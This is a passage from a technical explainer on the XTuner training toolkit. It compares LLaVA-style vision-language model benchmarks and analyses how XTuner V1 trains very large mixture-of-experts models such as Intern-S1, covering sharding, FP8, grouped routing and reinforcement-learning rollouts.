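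Replacing Vicuna with InternLM2-7B raised the English MMBench score by 5.6 points and the Chinese score by 10.7. The LLaVA data is in English, so the extra gain in Chinese probably came from InternLM2's original training. Moving from 7B to 20B helped less. The 20B model scored higher on seven of the model card's eleven measures and lower on the other four, including MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images.

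LLaVA-InternLM2-7B also beat the first Llama 3 model on MMBench and SEED-Bench, even though its recipe trained only adapters and the Llama 3 recipe trained the whole language model. This suggests that choosing a suitable language model can matter more than full fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that adapters are better, because the two start from different language models.

The cards for the Llama 3 models make their progress over LLaVA-1.5 on SEED-Bench images look larger than it was. They list LLaVA-1.5-7B at 60.5, well below both the paper's figure and the score from XTuner's own run. Against either of those scores, the first Llama 3 model's lead shrinks from 9.3 points to less than 4.

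### What more data did for the Llama 3 model

The two Llama 3 models allow a cleaner comparison, because the team trained the same parts of both. For v1.1, it replaced the data in both training stages with sets about twice as large. The new captions came from ShareGPT4V, and the new instruction data was a mixture prepared for InternVL, another family of vision-language models from the same laboratory.

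The results improved on eight of the thirteen benchmarks, but unevenly:

| Benchmark | First version | v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 60.9 | 70.0 |
| MMStar (questions that require the image) | 38.2 | 45.1 |
| MMBench, Chinese test | 61.6 | 66.4 |
| MMBench, English test | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| TextVQA (text in photos) | 58.0 | 59.0 |
| MMMU | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| POPE (objects that aren't there) | 87.2 | 86.4 |
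| GQA (objects and their relations) | 63.5 | 62.6 |

(The card for the Phi-3 model gives v1.1 a slightly higher MMMU score, 37.1.)

The large gains probably came from the data, since the trained parts didn't change. It is unclear from the comparison which stage's data mattered, or whether the benefit came from better examples or from twice as many training steps. With only one published run of each version, differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

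Training on similar questions may also explain why the score on science diagrams rose 9 points while the MMMU score barely changed. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, adding GQA's training data raised the GQA score from 51.4 to 62.0 but the MME score by only about 1%.

In XTuner's other comparisons, the effects of the data and of the trained parts are harder to separate. The first Llama 3 model used the same data as LLaVA-1.5 but a different language model, and added LoRA to CLIP. XTuner's *llava phi 3 mini GGUF* lists the same datasets as v1.1, but the team changed the language model, trained all of CLIP and went through the instruction data twice. The resulting model matched or beat v1.1 on about half of the tests with roughly half as many parameters, but the scores don't show how much of that is due to Phi-3.

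Other developers have continued to use v1.1. In mid-2026 XTuner's Hugging Face page showed 23,400 downloads for one version of it, far more than PyPI's monthly count for the toolkit. Tencent's video-generation model, HunyuanCustom, includes XTuner's *llava llama 3 8b v1 1* in its files. The Hugging Face user JoVal26 fine-tuned it further for medical images as *ja med clef model*.

### Fine-tuning image models in V1

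When XTuner V1 appeared in September 2025, developers could download strong vision-language models instead of assembling their own. V1 therefore starts from a finished model in which the encoder, projector and language model already work together, and its tutorials have no alignment stage.

XTuner's *Model* lists four supported families. Qwen3-VL, which also accepts video, comes in sizes from 4B to 235B, and InternVL3.5 from 1B to 30B. Qwen3.5-VL has one listed size, 35B. The fourth is the laboratory's own Intern-S1, a model for scientific work, which has a smaller version called Intern-S1-mini.

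XTuner's *Multimodal Large Model Fine-tuning* uses Intern-S1-mini, which has about 8B parameters. The user writes the examples in OpenAI's message format, adds the width and height of each image, and starts training on eight GPUs with one command. If the initial loss is between about 1 and 2, the pretrained weights have loaded correctly.

For more control, the user writes a short Python script. The sample script in XTuner's *Fine-tuning Multimodal Large Models with Trainer* combines a text-only dataset with an image dataset and sets how often to repeat each. It packs training examples of up to 8,192 tokens into sequences of up to 16,384. Its low learning rate, 0.000001, suits small adjustments to a model that can already interpret images.

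These examples don't set up an adapter, so an 8B model needs the full 128 GB, or 16 GB on each of eight GPUs with full sharding, plus memory for activations. The documentation includes an image-and-text run for one GPU, but that run uses a tiny version of Intern-S1 and is only meant to check the installation.

Starting from a finished model also takes far less data. In *Intern-Decision* (October 2026), Zhu, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of 0.8B, 2B and 4B to choose among fixed options, such as the next move in a game or the next click on a web page. They froze the vision encoder and projector and trained the language model on four GPUs. They used 17,880 examples, less than 2% of what the original LLaVA-1.5 recipe used, and 5,500 of them included images. Two passes through the data took 156 updates. The 4B model averaged 90.0% across seven test sets, none of which measured its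 handling of images. Zhu and colleagues used XTuner to run the accuracy tests, but they don't state which software they used to train the models.

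## From September 2025: XTuner V1 and very large mixture-of-experts models

XTuner V1 has the same name and licence as the 0.x toolkit but serves different users. The InternLM team built it to train mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions of parameters, including the laboratory's own. V1 handles pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

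### No built-in LoRA or QLoRA

V1 has no option for LoRA or QLoRA. In July 2026, its trainer code accepted only a fixed list of settings, none of which concerned adapters or 4-bit weights. Neither XTuner's *Training Configuration*, which explains how to set up a run, nor its list of supported models mentions adapters. A programmer could add them, but V1 normally trains every parameter. Doing so takes 9.6 GB of memory, not counting activations, even for Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest text model on the list.

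V1's installation guide lists 8 GB of memory as the requirement for a single-GPU test, which only confirms that the software works. The test trains a miniature version of Qwen3. Its loss starts at 12.1, about what random guessing over Qwen3's vocabulary would produce, so the model evidently starts with untrained weights.

The old toolkit is therefore the better fit for someone with one small GPU. In September 2026, `pip install -U xtuner` still installed it, as version 0.2.0. The newest model in that version's release notes is InternLM3 8B, from January 2025. For later models such as Qwen3, a toolkit like Unsloth or ms-swift is a safer choice.

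### Why mixture-of-experts models are hard to train

In an ordinary (dense) language model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router calculates a probability pᵢ for each expert from the token's vector x. The layer runs the K experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their weighted outputs:

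output = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the K chosen experts

Qwen3-235B, the language model inside Intern-S1, has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion for each token. It therefore needs about as much computation per token as a dense 22B model, but training requires memory for all 235 billion.

This makes it hard to use many GPUs efficiently. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on the company's framework for training large models, explains that a larger dense model needs more GPUs but also gives them more computation. A larger MoE model also needs more GPUs to hold it in memory, but its computation doesn't grow to match, so communication takes up a larger share of the time.

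The usual solution is expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. Each token's vector travels to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. NVIDIA found that, without optimization, these exchanges could take up to 60% of training time for DeepSeek-V3, whose experts are spread over several servers.

Some experts also receive far more tokens than others. One remedy is to set a capacity for each expert and drop the excess tokens, which then skip that expert. Dropless training processes every token, but the number of tokens each GPU will receive isn't known in advance.

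Suppose eight GPUs share the experts of Qwen3-235B and each starts with 65,536 tokens. Every token goes to eight experts, and its vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8 KB. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, each GPU receives 524,288 vectors, or 4.3 GB. A GPU with three times that share receives 12.9 GB, and if the router sent every token only to experts on one GPU, that GPU would receive 34 GB. If the data exceeds a GPU's free memory, the run crashes. Even when it fits, the other GPUs have to wait for the busiest one.

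XTuner's *Megatron MoE Training Benchmark and Tuning Guide* measures the slowdown. Megatron processed 645 tokens per GPU per second when each expert's capacity was set to the average load, and 494 when capacity was five times that, so that popular experts could take many more tokens.

### Sharding instead of 3D parallelism

Developers have usually trained very large models with 3D parallelism, which combines data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across GPUs, which requires frequent communication and leaves each GPU with smaller, less efficient multiplications. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a few of the layers, which leaves some GPUs idle at the start and end of each step. MoE training usually adds expert parallelism.

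V1 relies mainly on full sharding with FSDP. Intern-S1 has 241 billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each take about 3.9 TB, or 15 GB on each of 256 GPUs, not counting activations. Before running a layer, each GPU has to fetch all of that layer's weights, including every expert's. Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so each layer's weights take about 5 GB in 16-bit precision.

Each GPU keeps its own tokens and runs the experts on them, so its total work hardly changes when some experts receive more tokens than others. This removes the main cause of the memory spikes.

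The disadvantage is that GPUs have to exchange a lot of data. Each GPU needs the full set of weights in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, and then has to share its gradients. For Qwen3-235B this comes to about 1.4 TB per GPU in each step, however many tokens the GPU processes. Long sequences help because the GPU can transfer data while it computes, and they give it more time to do so. At 2,000 tokens per second, a sequence of 65,536 tokens takes 33 seconds to process, while one of 4,096 tokens takes only 2 seconds.

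InternLM claims that V1 can train 200B models on 64k-token sequences without sequence parallelism. This appears possible but tight. With gradient checkpointing, Qwen3-235B keeps about 770 KB of activations per token, or 50 GB for 65,536 tokens. Adding the 15 GB of sharded data and 5 GB for the current layer brings the total to 70 GB on an 80 GB card, before any working space. V1 can optionally move activations to the computer's main memory, which would free space on the card.

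For models of around 600B, InternLM recommends expert parallelism within a single server. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers, so fetching a whole layer means fetching about 22 GB. If eight GPUs divide the experts, each fetches only about 3 GB. Links between GPUs within a server are also much faster than links between servers. However, any expert parallelism brings back the problem of uneven load.

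### How V1's speed compares with Megatron's

InternLM also claims that V1 is the first system in which FSDP trains MoE models above 200B parameters faster than 3D parallelism does. The text of the README doesn't give the model, sequence length or number of GPUs behind this claim, but V1's documentation has separate figures for Megatron and V1.

The team tuned Megatron on Qwen3-235B, using 256 H800s. The H800 is a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between GPUs. An early configuration processed 924 tokens per GPU per second. The team reached 1,541 by turning off tensor parallelism, using 32 pipeline stages instead of 8, and recomputing activations to free memory for four sequences at a time.

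This was a serious attempt to make Megatron fast. It reached 228 trillion operations per second on each GPU, or 23% of the chip's peak. According to XTuner's guide, NVIDIA's own 3D-parallel runs on 256 H100s had reached at most 200 trillion.

For V1, XTuner's *FP8 Training* reports 2,000 tokens per GPU per second with no tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism. It names neither the model nor the type of GPU. The table sets these results beside NVIDIA's figures from March 2026, all in 16-bit precision:

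| Software | Model | GPUs | Sequence length | Tokens per GPU per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron, tuned by the XTuner team | Qwen3-235B | 256 H800 | 4,096 | 1,541 |
| XTuner V1 | Not named | 256, type not named | 65,536 | 2,000 |
| Megatron, tuned by NVIDIA | Qwen3-235B | 256 H100 | 4,096 | 2,132 |
| Megatron, tuned by NVIDIA | Qwen3-235B | 256 GB200 | 4,096 | 5,100 |

V1's figure is 30% higher than the team's Megatron result, but the two runs probably differed in more than the software. Long documents need much more computation per token. NVIDIA's results for Qwen3-235B imply about 148 billion operations per token at a length of 4,096 and 739 billion at 131,072, so a 65,536-token document would need roughly 434 billion per token. To process such documents at 2,000 tokens per second, V1 would have to reach 88% of an H800's peak speed, which is implausibly high.

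The team more likely used a smaller model or packed many short examples into each sequence. If the team trained Qwen3-235B on short examples, V1 ran at about 30% of peak, which is believable. V1 may therefore have been faster than Megatron at release, but the published figures don't prove it.

NVIDIA's tests give the claim some support. XTuner's guide cites a run in which FSDP with recomputation reached 276 trillion operations per second in Megatron, compared with 200 trillion for 3D parallelism, but an unreleased version of Megatron that overlapped communication with computation also reached 276 trillion. By March 2026 NVIDIA had raised the figure to 320 trillion, which corresponds to the 2,132 tokens per second in the table. NVIDIA's lead over the XTuner team's Megatron result may come partly from the H100's faster links. The newer GB200 more than doubles the speed, so the chip can matter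 more than the software.

All the Megatron results in the table used artificially even routing. Real routing would slow Megatron down but should have little effect on V1 when it runs without expert parallelism. The published comparisons therefore leave out the conditions in which V1's design should help most.

### Ascend chips

InternLM says V1 trains more efficiently on Huawei's Ascend A3 Supernode than on NVIDIA's H800. The README's text gives no figures for this claim and doesn't define efficiency, which could mean tokens per second or the share of a chip's peak speed.

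V1 also supports fewer models on Ascend than on NVIDIA GPUs. XTuner lists Intern-S1, InternVL and the Qwen3 models as working on Ascend in 16-bit precision, but not GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, which V1 can still train only on NVIDIA GPUs.

### Intern-S1: 8-bit training and balanced lengths

Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1 in July 2025. The laboratory built it by combining Qwen3-235B with a 6B image encoder and training the combined model further on 5 trillion tokens. The model's paper, *Intern-S1* (2025), describes the methods that became part of V1.

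One of these is FP8 training, which does most matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers. Eight bits cover only a limited range, so the software rescales the numbers in small groups, typically of 128 values. The image encoder stays in 16-bit precision to keep training stable. In a comparison in V1's documentation, FP8 raised throughput by 22%, from 2,000 to 2,450 tokens per GPU per second, with the same sequence length and number of GPUs.

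The other method deals with documents of different lengths. Two packed sequences can contain the same number of tokens but need very different amounts of computation. Attention compares 32 times as many pairs of tokens in one document of 32,768 tokens as in 32 documents of 1,024 tokens each. Under FSDP, all the GPUs fetch each layer together, so those with short documents wait for those with long ones.

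To address this, the team packed documents at random, noted the longest document in each pack, and sorted nearby packs by that length. GPUs then work on similar packs at the same time. The paper reports an average speedup of 2x but doesn't give the data, the number of GPUs or the separate timings. The gain would depend heavily on how much the documents vary in length.

For reinforcement learning, the same GPUs alternate between generating answers (the rollout step) and training on them. LMDeploy runs the rollouts with the experts divided among eight GPUs, and XTuner then trains the model without expert parallelism. The team chose this arrangement to avoid memory spikes on long sequences, but the paper doesn't compare its speed with that of other arrangements.

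### Intern-S1-Pro: one trillion parameters

In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, which has one trillion parameters. The team made it by expanding Intern-S1 to four times as many experts while keeping the number of active parameters about the same. At this size the team needed expert parallelism for training too, so it changed the router to keep the load even.

An ordinary router can choose any eight experts for a token, even if several are on the same GPU. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a grouped router that divides the experts into eight groups, one per GPU, and chooses the best expert in each group. Every token therefore goes to one expert on each of the eight GPUs. If each GPU starts with 65,536 tokens, each receives 524,288 vectors, however often each expert is chosen. This removes the memory spikes caused by uneven loads across GPUs.

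The tradeoff is that when a token's two best experts are on the same GPU, the router can use only one of them. The paper doesn't compare the speed or quality of grouped and ordinary routing at full scale, but it reports a smaller test of two ways to fill the groups when expanding a model, run on a 30B model over 2,000 training steps. When every group started with copies of the experts that the original router had ranked first or second, the expanded model slightly outperformed the original. When the groups started with experts of different ranks, its score fell by more than 20 points.

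The paper reports that training efficiency was about 20% lower than for Intern-S1, but gives no throughput for either model. The new model is four times the size, but the computation per token barely changed, which helps explain why the loss is so small. Most of the added overhead comes from storing and moving the extra experts.

Reinforcement learning raised another difficulty because LMDeploy and XTuner perform the same calculations with slightly different code, which can produce slightly different results. In an MoE model, a tiny difference can change which expert the router chooses, and XTuner may then assign quite different probabilities to the text that LMDeploy generated. Training uses those probabilities to update the model, so these errors can make training unstable.

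The team's main remedy was router replay. LMDeploy records the experts chosen for every token in every layer, and XTuner uses the same ones during training. In Qwen3-235B, each token goes through eight experts in each of 94 layers, or 752 choices in all. The team sends these records through a separate channel so that they don't delay the transfer of the answers.

The team also used different numerical precision for different parts of the model. The experts take up most of the memory and tolerate rounding relatively well, so they use FP8. Most other parts use 16 bits, and the final layer, which produces the probabilities, uses 32. In a test on a 30B MoE model, accuracy with mixed precision closely followed that of 16-bit training. The paper has no such comparison for the trillion-parameter model, and it doesn't measure the effect of router replay separately.

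### Intern-S2-Preview: faster reinforcement learning

For Intern-S2-Preview, which appeared in August 2026 with a main version of 397B parameters, the team focused on rollout time. Some answers are much longer than others, so most GPUs could sit idle while a few finish the longest ones.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a system in which LMDeploy generates answers until it has enough finished ones for a training batch, and pauses the rest, keeping the text written so far. XTuner then updates the model on the same GPUs, and LMDeploy continues the paused answers with the new weights.

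An answer can therefore contain text from several versions of the model. For each token, the system records which version produced it and with what probability. During training, it weights the token by the ratio of its current probability to the recorded one, within fixed limits. It discards an answer if the oldest part is more than three updates old. The paper explains why this should keep the GPUs busy but doesn't report how much time it saves.

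The team does give figures for speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation. A large model normally generates one token at a time. Here a small draft model proposes the next four tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. It accepts or rejects each one in a way that leaves its own probabilities unchanged, so the speedup doesn't alter the answers it tends to give.

The large model keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so a fixed draft model would make worse and worse guesses. The team therefore trains the draft model alongside it on the latest answers. According to the paper, this made rollouts about 2x faster and the whole reinforcement-learning process 1.7x faster. The two figures are consistent if rollouts originally took about 82% of the total time. Both speedups come from the team's own large training runs, but the paper doesn't give the underlying times or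 the number of GPUs.
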